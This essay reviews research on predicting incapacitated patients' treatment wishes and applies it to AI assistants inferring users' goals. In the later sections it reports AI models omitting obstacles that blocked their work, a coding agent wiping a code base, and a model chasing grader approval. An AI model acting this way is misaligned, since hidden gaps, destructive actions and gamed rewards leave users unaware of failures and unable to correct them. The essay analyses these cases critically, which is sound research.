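Training and feedback have done little to improve doctors' and relatives' guesses about what patients who can no longer speak for themselves would want. Some researchers therefore want to predict these patients' wishes from data, such as surveys of similar people or the patients' own emails.

### Relatives and a simple rule

The accuracy of the surrogates who decide now is the baseline for judging any such method. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler report an analysis that pooled 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. All the studies used paired prediction, and over 90% of the 151 imagined situations involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. Across 19,526 paired answers, surrogates correctly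 predicted patients' preferences about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint.

The three researchers then asked whether a method that knew nothing about the individual could do as well. They found polls and studies suggesting that most Americans regard being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate as no better than death. Many also want life-saving treatment if it has even a 1% chance of returning them to a state they would accept. From this the researchers made a rule:

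- Predict that the patient wants treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate.
- Otherwise, predict that the patient does not want it.

Many of the situations in the pooled studies were described without percentages, so for those the researchers used a rule based on whether the description of the patient's prospects was positive or negative. They tested the rule on the situations for which they knew both the surrogates' accuracy and the share of patients who wanted treatment. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these situations were easier, with familiar subjects such as comas and CPR.

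Within any one situation, the rule gives every patient the same answer. People who had often known the patient for decades were no more accurate, though they would make different mistakes. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients would refuse CPR in a coma. The rule is right about those 80 and wrong about the other 20. Relatives might be right about 70 of the 80 and 10 of the 20, which gives the same score, but half of the patients with the less common view would get what they wanted.

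### The Patient Preference Predictor and its personalized version

Shalowitz and colleagues considered their rule preliminary. They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. If a database showed that 90% of similar men would not want antibiotics in his condition, his doctor would have strong evidence that he would not want them either.

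Annette Rid and Wendler developed this idea in 2014 as the Patient Preference Predictor. As Funer and Hempeler (2026) describe it in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, researchers would ask many people about their background, health, attitudes and experiences, and about the treatment they would want in various imagined situations. A statistical model would use the answers to estimate how likely a patient is to want a particular treatment. Doctors and surrogates might simply discuss the estimate. Rid and Wendler also considered making it a "weak default", which would apply unless the surrogate objected, or a "strong default", which would apply unless there were compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values.

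Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, have since proposed a personalized version. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) describes fine-tuning an existing language model (training it further) on text by or about one person. The text could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. People could also answer questionnaires about treatment while they were well, and relatives could supply answers for someone who had already lost capacity.

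The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how they would want others to decide, and how strong and certain these preferences are. Earp and colleagues give the example of S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A survey might show that most women like her would refuse it, while her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

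Earp and colleagues want surrogates to keep whatever legal authority they have and treat the prediction as additional evidence. Patients could say in advance whether to use the model and which data to exclude. Surrogates seem open to the idea. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, which covers the original kind of predictor, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported it, though a common view was that surrogates should decide how to use it. Patients may be less attached to having their family decide. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

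Earp and colleagues set too low a standard when they argue that a personalized predictor need only be somewhat more accurate than surrogates, whose accuracy they say seems to hover around chance. Surrogates are right 68% of the time, well above chance, and a simple rule matched them on the situations where researchers compared the two. A model that uses a patient's private emails should also have to be more accurate than the rule, which needs no private data.

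### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a test that directly compares a language model's predictions of real patients' own preferences with predictions by their doctors or relatives. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, write that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of their own.

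The closest test used machine learning but no language model. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each would want CPR. They trained one model on demographic data, another on data likely to be in a medical record, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' own partners. The best model was 70.6% accurate on people whose answers it had not seen.

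The models probably beat a constant guess too. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* reports that 58.6% of people in a smaller Swiss sample from the same survey wanted CPR, so predicting it for everybody would have been right about 59% of the time. If the best model predicted CPR for the same share of people as wanted it, its kappa was about 0.39. The best kappa for doctors in the paired studies was about 0.34, although those doctors were judging much sicker patients. This is the best evidence so far that a model can do better than relatives, but it covers one treatment in one country.

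Two studies tested a language model on synthetic patients, whose choices researchers generate from real patients' answers. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from a study of people who had had cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, limits on health and cost. The researchers showed GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, some of a patient's choices and asked it to predict others. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (2026), the same five researchers did this with 605 synthetic patients, who each made six choices between two donor kidneys. The kidneys differed in waiting time and in how long they would work well or poorly.

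| Patient's other choices shown to GPT-4 | Correct on cancer treatment | Correct on kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 75.5% |
| 3 | – | 78.2% |
| 5 | 53% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 64% | – |
| 28 | 70.5% | – |

After seeing five of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted choices between kidneys correctly 80% of the time, but it did hardly better than chance on cancer treatment. The kidney choices may have been easier to predict, perhaps because most patients wanted the same things. GPT-4 predicted 75.5% of them correctly after seeing one choice, and seeing four more added only 4.5 percentage points. To find out how much it had learned about each patient, we would need to compare it with a rule that always picks the more popular kidney.

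Cheng and colleagues describe accuracy in the cancer test as comparable to that of surrogates. But the 68% figure for surrogates comes from different questions, mostly about life support, and synthetic patients have no relatives who could attempt the same predictions. The kidney choices also came from a statistical formula, which may make them more regular than real people's. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and newer ones may do better.

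Language models may not be the best tool for predicting preferences. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people decided which patients should receive a donated kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's decisions made them little or no better at predicting the rest. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples was right 82% of the time when people had to choose, and 76% when they could also be undecided. These were moral judgements about other people's treatment, so the result may not hold for patients' choices about their own.

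Higher figures for language models are harder to interpret. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent meant to represent a person's values in planning future care. Such agreement is a fair test of prediction only if people give their own answers before seeing the agent's.

Earp and colleagues put more weight on a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and used the interviews to build simulations of them. The participants took a general social survey twice, two weeks apart, and the simulations matched their answers about 85% as well as the participants matched their own. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80%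 of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68% of them (0.85 × 0.80), the same figure as for surrogates in the pooled studies. Dividing by people's own consistency is a sensible way to allow for unstable preferences, but surrogates' scores would need the same adjustment before the two could be compared.

### The patient's own reasons

Some philosophers object that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect the patient. A man might refuse a ventilator because he watched his brother die on one, and a model might correctly predict his refusal from his age and religion. On this view, people who decide for him should rely on his own reasons and values.

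The personalized predictor partly answers this objection, because it would use what the patient has written and chosen. Earp and colleagues add that we do not require relatives to understand the patient's reasons. It helps to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. This is a good reply, but a relative often knows such a thing because Grandpa said it, and a model's inference from other evidence has less authority as a statement of his wishes.

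Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalized predictor cannot solve the problem. If the patient's emails contain a clear statement about life support, doctors and relatives should read the statement itself, because fine-tuning loses the date, the recipient and whether the patient was joking. If the emails contain nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from the general population but may still sound like the patient. She proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and show them word for word with their date and source, leaving the family and doctors to interpret them.

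Her search tool seems better when there is a clear statement to find. But evidence can also be spread over many small choices. The neural network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* predicted new decisions from 20 earlier ones, none of which contained the answer by itself. A predictor might combine evidence about treatment in the same way, which a search tool would not do. Those 20 decisions were direct answers to similar questions, though, and years of ordinary emails may reveal far less.

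### Imagined choices

Nearly all the tests compare predictions with what people say they would want in a hypothetical illness. Earp and colleagues reply that tests of surrogates have the same weakness. They suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and asking them again if they recover. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* points out that changes in patients' preferences limit both human and AI predictions.

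A University of Washington researcher hopes to test models on data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, according to Ars Technica. He is aiming for about two-thirds accuracy. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and can say whether it was right. Patients who refuse life support are less likely to survive, so the test could miss many of the people who did not want treatment.

Developers also have to decide what the model should predict. In a BMJ blog post, a team that considered building a resuscitation predictor asks whether to predict the instruction in a patient's record or the one the patient would have wanted. A model trained on hospital records could learn to repeat doctors' misjudgements, and would then score well when tested on other records from the same doctors.

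Earp and colleagues aim for treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even when the patient would actually have chosen otherwise. They would not withhold an intravenous drug merely because a morbid fear of needles would have led the patient to refuse it. This is close to aiming for an informed preference, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If the patient had said no and the model predicted yes, a researcher would have to decide whether the model was wrong or its prediction fit the patient's values better than the patient's own answer.

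### Patients with unusual views

High average accuracy can hide errors that all affect the same people. In the Swiss survey, 92.2% of respondents would forgo life-prolonging treatment if they faced a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. Predicting refusal for everyone would therefore be 92% accurate, but doctors who followed that prediction might let the other patients die against their wishes.

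Earp and colleagues argue that the personalized predictor could work for a patient who doesn't resemble other people, provided it had enough data about that patient. Starke and Jox, who both later helped to build the Swiss models, doubted this because they thought a language model might repeat the most common views in its original training data even after fine-tuning. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can control how strongly the new data affects the model, and that only experiments can show how well this works. Such experiments should report accuracy separately for people who hold the less common view, because the overall figure would barely change if the model misjudged nearly all of them.

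*Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalized patients. In the US, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of mistrust and partly because of cultural differences in preferences. A model predicting preferences without data on ethnicity could miss these real differences, but including ethnicity could lead it to predict that a Black patient wanted CPR when she did not. Surrogates have also worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

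### Predictions in place of conversations

A confident prediction might discourage doctors from talking to the patient or the family. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models can sound confident with or without good evidence, and they want the predictor to report its uncertainty. In the kidney test, GPT-4's confidence averaged between 75 and 80 out of 100, close to its accuracy. But average confidence could match accuracy even if the model were no more confident in its correct predictions than in its wrong ones, and a family deciding about one patient needs to know how far to trust that particular prediction.

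Funer and Hempeler argue that what patients have said they want should take priority over any prediction, however accurate. A clear statement is usually better evidence than a prediction, and making one is also an act of self-determination, because the patient is deciding something and not only revealing a preference. They accept that predictors may help when there is no such statement, but want developers to put more effort into digital tools that help people record their wishes while they still can.

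Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success. They like another group's suggestion that the predictor could fill in a draft directive, which the person would then correct. This would let people catch the model's errors while they could still speak for themselves, and might start a conversation with their doctor or family. But the draft could also influence their answers. Someone with no settled preference about ventilators might accept the model's answer, and the directive would then record the model's guess as the patient's own decision. Researchers could test for this by giving some people a blank form and others drafts with different answers filled in.

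## What this means for AI assistants that infer users' goals

Someone who asks an AI assistant to plan a trip or draft a letter rarely says everything that matters to them, so the assistant has to infer the rest, much as a doctor or lawyer does. The research on professionals supports two quite different views of how much the assistant's mistakes matter.

On the first reading, people delegate successfully to professionals who understand them imperfectly. Doctors in most of the paired studies did little better than chance at predicting their patients' answers, yet about nine in ten women with early breast cancer had the operation that fit their goals, probably in part because they could tell the surgeon what they wanted. A 2018 definition of AI alignment fits this reading, since it counts an assistant as aligned with its user if it is trying to do what the user wants, even if it is wrong about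 what that is. Such an assistant can be useful long before it understands its users well. It may book an aisle seat for someone who prefers the window, but it will change the booking when she objects.

In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat assistance as a cooperative game in which the assistant and the user share a goal that only the user knows at the start. The assistant learns about the goal by asking questions, or by acting and receiving corrections. The researchers warn that some mistakes can't be undone, and cite a Replit coding agent that wiped a company's code base in a test run.

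On the second reading, the evidence about professionals is a warning, because people can correct only the errors they notice. If most misjudged clients keep quiet, as Susan did about her mastectomy, professionals' apparent success is weaker support for the first reading than it looks.

### Which errors users correct

Under both interpretations, assistants will misjudge what users want. The interpretations differ on how many of these mistakes users will catch, which depends on whether the error is visible, whether the user can trace it to a misjudgment of what she wanted, and whether she notices it in time to undo it.

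Users can easily see a wrong seat on a booking, but not a cheaper flight that the assistant left out, just as Susan did not know about the treatment she would have chosen. Even when users notice a problem, they may not identify its cause. Suppose a man asks for a restaurant for his mother's birthday, the assistant assumes he wants somewhere lively, and he can hardly hear her all evening. He may blame the restaurant, and next year the assistant will suggest a similar one. Similarly, the malpractice claimants interviewed by Melville and colleagues blamed others in the legal system rather than their own lawyer.

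An assistant can understand a request correctly and still fail to tell the user that it couldn't complete it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which announced two models in November 2026, reports that the new models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a user asks for a summary of five reports and the assistant can open only four, a fluent summary gives her no reason to suspect a gap, so she loses the chance to say what the assistant should do instead. OpenAI reports that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduces these omissions.

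Let *m* be the share of tasks that the assistant misreads, and *d* the share of those misreadings that the user catches in time. The share of all tasks with an uncorrected misreading is then

*m*(1 − *d*)

Even a fairly alert user may have a modest *d*. If 85% of misreadings are visible, she traces 85% of those to the assistant, and 85% of the ones she traces can still be undone, then *d* is only 0.61.

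An assistant could lower *m* by asking users what they want before it answers or acts, but these clarifying questions may also affect *d*. The table uses invented figures for 100 tasks.

| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks misread | 30 | 20 |
| Share of misreadings caught in time | 60% | 40% |
| Misreadings caught | 18 | 8 |
| Misreadings left uncorrected | 12 | 12 |

The questions prevent a third of the misreadings and the user makes ten fewer corrections, but she still misses as many misreadings as before. She will probably overestimate how much the assistant has improved, because the errors she notices have fallen by more than half. To reduce the number she misses, the questions would have to cut *m* to 0.20 while keeping *d* above 0.40.

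### Do clarifying questions make people check less?

An experiment with 180 people in *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the fall in *d* is a real risk. The experiment gave each participant three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the participant had not yet stated. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the participant could prefer to install it themselves or have someone else do it.

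Half the participants received the assistant's plan straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the plan followed their answers. The researchers had prepared the paragraphs of the plans in advance to control the errors. Everyone saw one correct plan and two that each broke one requirement. For example, a plan might let someone install the lock herself, as she wished, but specify a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the plan. Participants could accept the plan unchanged, or select parts to change and write a request to the assistant.

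| | No questions | Two questions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing the plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds | 0.003 |
| Time evaluating it afterwards | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds | 0.024 |
| Opened a source | 46% of plans | 37% | 0.22 |
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
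| Named the error in a request | 38% of faulty plans | 30% | 0.14 |
| Later said they had noticed the error | 50% of faulty plans | 40% | 0.075 |
| Confidence in using the plan, out of 100 | 61.1 | 68.1 | 0.032 |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.020 |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0.043 |
| Felt a need to double-check, out of 7 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 0.009 |

People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, were more satisfied, spent less time on the plans and accepted more faulty ones. Their general trust in the assistant did not clearly change. They had discussed something with the assistant, but they seem to have assumed it knew more than they had told it. Similarly, the patients were sure their physician knew their wishes about resuscitation, although few had ever discussed them.

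Questions did not make participants worse at telling good plans from bad ones. Participants accepted correct plans 22 percentage points more often than faulty ones without questions, and 24 points more often with them. Those who were asked questions accepted more plans of both kinds. Some of that was reasonable, because the plans suited them better. Someone in the other group might have rejected a faulty plan only because she disliked its choice of hotel. How often participants noticed and named the errors is therefore a fairer test of whether they overlooked more of them. Both rates were 8 to 10 points lower with questions, but chance could explain either difference.

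The better evidence comes from comparing errors within the group that answered questions. People kept the faulty paragraph 72% of the time when it dealt with a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 59% of the time when it dealt with the part the assistant had not asked about (*p* = 0.037). They named the error in 23% of plans when the assistant had asked about that part and 37% when it had not (*p* = 0.019). The figures for the unasked part are almost the same as for people who answered no questions. Asking about installation seems to have made people less likely to check the installation date, without affecting how well they checked the rest.

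Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange itself may make a topic feel settled, or that people may skim a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the assistant always used the answers it received.

People also did not always ask for a correction when they noticed an error, even though asking took a sentence or two. After explaining each planted error, the researchers asked participants whether they had spotted it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error. When they had only suspected that something was wrong, they kept it 90% of the time, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%).

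### Mistakes about preferences

The planted errors broke requirements that participants had been told to apply, so they were not misreadings of what someone wanted. But the design also produced some accidental misreadings, and we can roughly estimate how often. When the assistant did not ask about a preference, the researchers chose between the two options at random. If every participant preferred one option in each pair, all three random choices would suit her only one time in eight (0.5³). By this estimate, about 88% of the plans made without questions contained something the participant would not have picked, yet participants asked for a change because of a preference in only 19% of cases.

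With two questions, only one preference was left to chance, so about half the plans contained an option the participant would not have picked. Requests based on preferences fell to 11%. On these assumptions, the share of plans with a misread preference that went uncorrected fell from at least two-thirds to half or less. This is a large gain, and participants found the two questions useful and not very tiring.

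Many participants probably cared little about some of these choices, and some may have had no preference until the assistant asked. A real assistant would also guess better than chance. Still, people who saw only the option chosen for them seldom asked for the other. Mulley and colleagues worry about this kind of misreading, and users seem not to point it out to AI assistants either.

Clarifying questions can therefore reduce mistakes about the preferences they cover while making other mistakes on the same topic harder to catch. If people accept 52% of faulty plans instead of 39%, the questions have to prevent a quarter of all faults to keep the number accepted from rising (1 − 39/52). If we instead count the errors that people failed to name, which rose from 62% to 70%, the questions have to prevent only about 11% of errors. A question about who will install a lock can't prevent a mistake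 about the delivery date, so an assistant that makes many mistakes its questions don't cover could do worse by asking.

Both figures come from a task with nothing personal at stake, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money. But checking was also unusually easy because the requirements were on the screen. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that could be detected by reading the sources.

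Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants should run extra checks on the topics they have asked about, since users are least likely to catch errors there. After proposing a schedule, an assistant might also ask people to compare it with their requirements. Both ideas are sensible, but the experiment did not test them.

### When to ask and when to act

An assistant doesn't have to ask before every task. It can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed a method, called REVOIR, for choosing between the two. The assistant lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely each is. It then imagines how the user would reply to different questions, and how much better its answer would be as a result. It asks only if

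value of asking > value of acting now

Each side includes the user's effort, and the value of acting includes what the assistant could learn from a correction.

Suppose someone asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant estimates a 70% chance that she means the 1947 film and a 30% chance that she means the 1994 remake. A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each question or correction subtracts 0.1 for her effort.

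- If the assistant asks first, the result is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.90.
- If it answers and she cannot correct it, the result is worth 0.70 on average.
- If it answers and she corrects every mistake, the result is worth 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.97.

The assistant should therefore ask first if its answer will be final, and answer at once if the user can correct it. But if she catches only a share *d* of its mistakes, answering at once is worth 0.70 + 0.27*d*, which exceeds the 0.90 from asking only if *d* is above 0.74. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered no questions said they had noticed only half of the planted errors. If the user also notices only half, the assistant should ask about Santa first.

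Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions of this kind, with a language model playing the user. At the middle of seven settings, an assistant based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B asked an average of 4.4 questions when its answer was final and 2.2 when the user could correct it. With an average of 1.3 corrections, its answers scored slightly higher, at 0.57 out of 1 against 0.55 when the answer was final. Answering immediately, with no questions or corrections, scored 0.49. By contrast, ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in words before each step, asked more questions when corrections were possible (4.5) than when they were not (3.8).

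With ReAct, GPT-5.4-mini generally asked fewer questions at higher reasoning effort, and its answers did not consistently improve. The researchers think the model spent the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether to ask.

Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often did well by covering several interpretations. It answered the question about Santa by listing actors from five versions of the story. The scoring favoured this approach because it did not penalize long answers. But a list also shows the user that her question could be read in more than one way, a benefit the scores do not measure. If the assistant names one actor without identifying the film, she may leave with the wrong name.

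In a second test, the assistant had to prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for people with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. After seeing examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%. An assistant that asked constantly satisfied only about half of the preferences. It either asked about the wrong things or failed to act on the answers. Failing to act on them would resemble SUPPORT, where nurses gathered patients' wishes but treatment hardly changed.

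These results depend on simulated users who check every answer against what they meant. When corrections are possible, REVOIR also sets the chance of a correction roughly equal to its own chance of being wrong, which in effect assumes that users notice every mistake. REVOIR still did well with a less cooperative simulated user, who sometimes answered questions with "Just go with your best guess", but that user was no worse at spotting errors.

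To compare the simulated user with people, the researchers asked nine members of their university to read conversations, with a note on what the person asking had meant, and judge whether the last answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user on 72 of 89 conversations (81%). Because most answers were satisfactory, agreement beyond chance was modest (kappa of about 0.37), close to that of the best doctors in the paired studies. People would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Six of those 10 looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the person asking had meant. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that real users would accept some misreadings that the simulated user corrects, even when they can see the intended meaning.

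### Learning which questions to ask

If users will answer only a few questions, the assistant has to choose good ones. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a language model to do this for people who want a particular image. They began with very detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model put questions to a simulated user who knew the full description, and then wrote its own description of the image. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that it had recovered:

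reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

The untrained model recovered 28% of the hidden details when it could ask one question for each, and the trained model recovered 78%. When neither could ask anything, they recovered 15% and 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses. When the trained model could decide when to stop asking, it usually asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

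The researchers then tested both models with 76 people over 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, described it, and answered questions for as long as they liked, up to 15. With the trained model they answered 2.8 questions on average, compared with 4.9 for the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. The results also came closer to the photograph. Image similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, rose by 0.016 over the participant's first request with the trained model and by 0.009 with the untrained one. Both gains are small, but many of the first requests were already long and detailed.

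The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer and drew longer answers, so people read and wrote more in total (267 words per round against 195). Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that participants stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. If so, the experiment by Zheng and colleagues is a reason for caution, because it found that people can feel understood on matters they have never discussed. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants could not correct the image, because the assistant produced it only once, at the end of the round.

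Unlike Susan, the participants could look throughout at a photograph of exactly what they wanted, and they still left out details that a good question could recover. People choosing a career or a medical treatment have no such photograph. Better questions might help them form a preference as well as state one, but this study can't show whether that would happen, or whether the assistant would steer them towards its own suggestion.

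### How assistants differ from professionals

Researchers have tested some of the lessons from professionals on AI assistants, while others are still analogies.

| Lesson from professionals | Evidence for AI assistants |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood is a poor sign of being understood | Tested with 180 people on everyday plans |
| Well-chosen questions lead to better results | Tested with 76 people on images |
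| Whether to ask depends on how easily mistakes can be corrected | Tested with simulated users |
| People seldom report that a choice did not suit them | Indirect evidence from the random preferences |
| Feedback mainly teaches what most people want | Analogy |
| Advisers with other incentives may neglect the client's aims | Mostly analogy |
| A shared misconception harms the people with unusual wishes | Analogy |

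An assistant gets faster feedback than a surgeon. The user can object in the same conversation and get a new draft in seconds, whereas nobody can reverse a mastectomy. For letters, summaries and search results, this favours acting on the assistant's first interpretation of the request. Fast feedback is less reassuring once the assistant has sent the letter or paid for the flight.

Developers can also collect feedback from far more people than any doctor sees, but they have the same difficulty interpreting silence. If they had counted every plan that people accepted unchanged as a success, they would have included 52% of the faulty plans in the question group. More data of this kind would not reveal the error. They could instead adapt the audit that Mulley and colleagues proposed for the NHS, by showing a random sample of users the options the assistant passed over and asking whether they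 would have preferred one. An assistant might still learn mostly about the average user from this feedback, as the Akron physicians seem to have done about their patients. To find out, developers would have to compare its predictions with each person's own answers, as researchers should when they test predictions of patients' wishes.

A doctor may have only ten minutes with a patient because others are waiting, whereas an AI assistant is limited by its user's patience. Participants in the image study could answer up to 15 questions and expected a bonus for doing well, but half the rounds ended after three answers or fewer. An assistant that remembered earlier answers could spread its questions over many tasks, which a surgeon who meets a patient once can't do. It would then have to notice when an old answer no longer applied, and the research on seriously ill patients shows how often that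 can happen.

The first reading also assumes that the assistant is trying to do what the user wants, but incentives can pull it away from that goal. A lawyer who works for a share of the settlement earns nothing from getting the client an apology. Developers may reward an assistant for whatever they can measure. If they trained it to maximize satisfaction, it could learn to ask questions that made people feel understood, whether or not its answers improved. Pranav M R and colleagues avoided this by rewarding a model for recovering details they had hidden themselves, which is possible only when the trainer already knows what the user wants.

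Some people complain that something like this is already happening. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that it is very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. This is one writer's judgement of a new model, and he reports that some people like the model. A controlled test would train copies of a model with different graders, give them the same requests, and compare the results with what users had wanted.

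The largest difference between AI assistants and human professionals may be that many people use the same assistant. If two doctors each misread 30% of patients independently, they would both misread the same patient only 9% of the time, so a second opinion would often reveal the mistake. Asking the same model again helps much less, because it is likely to make the same assumption. If 80% of a million users wanted one thing and the assistant assumed that everyone did, it would misread 200,000 people, and it might misread many of them again on related tasks.

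Once somebody has found a repeated error, it is easier to fix in an AI model than among professionals. SUPPORT could not change the habits of physicians in five hospitals in two years, whereas a developer can change a model for all its users in one update. But an average satisfaction score would be a poor way to find the error, because the 800,000 satisfied users would outweigh the rest, many of whom would not complain.
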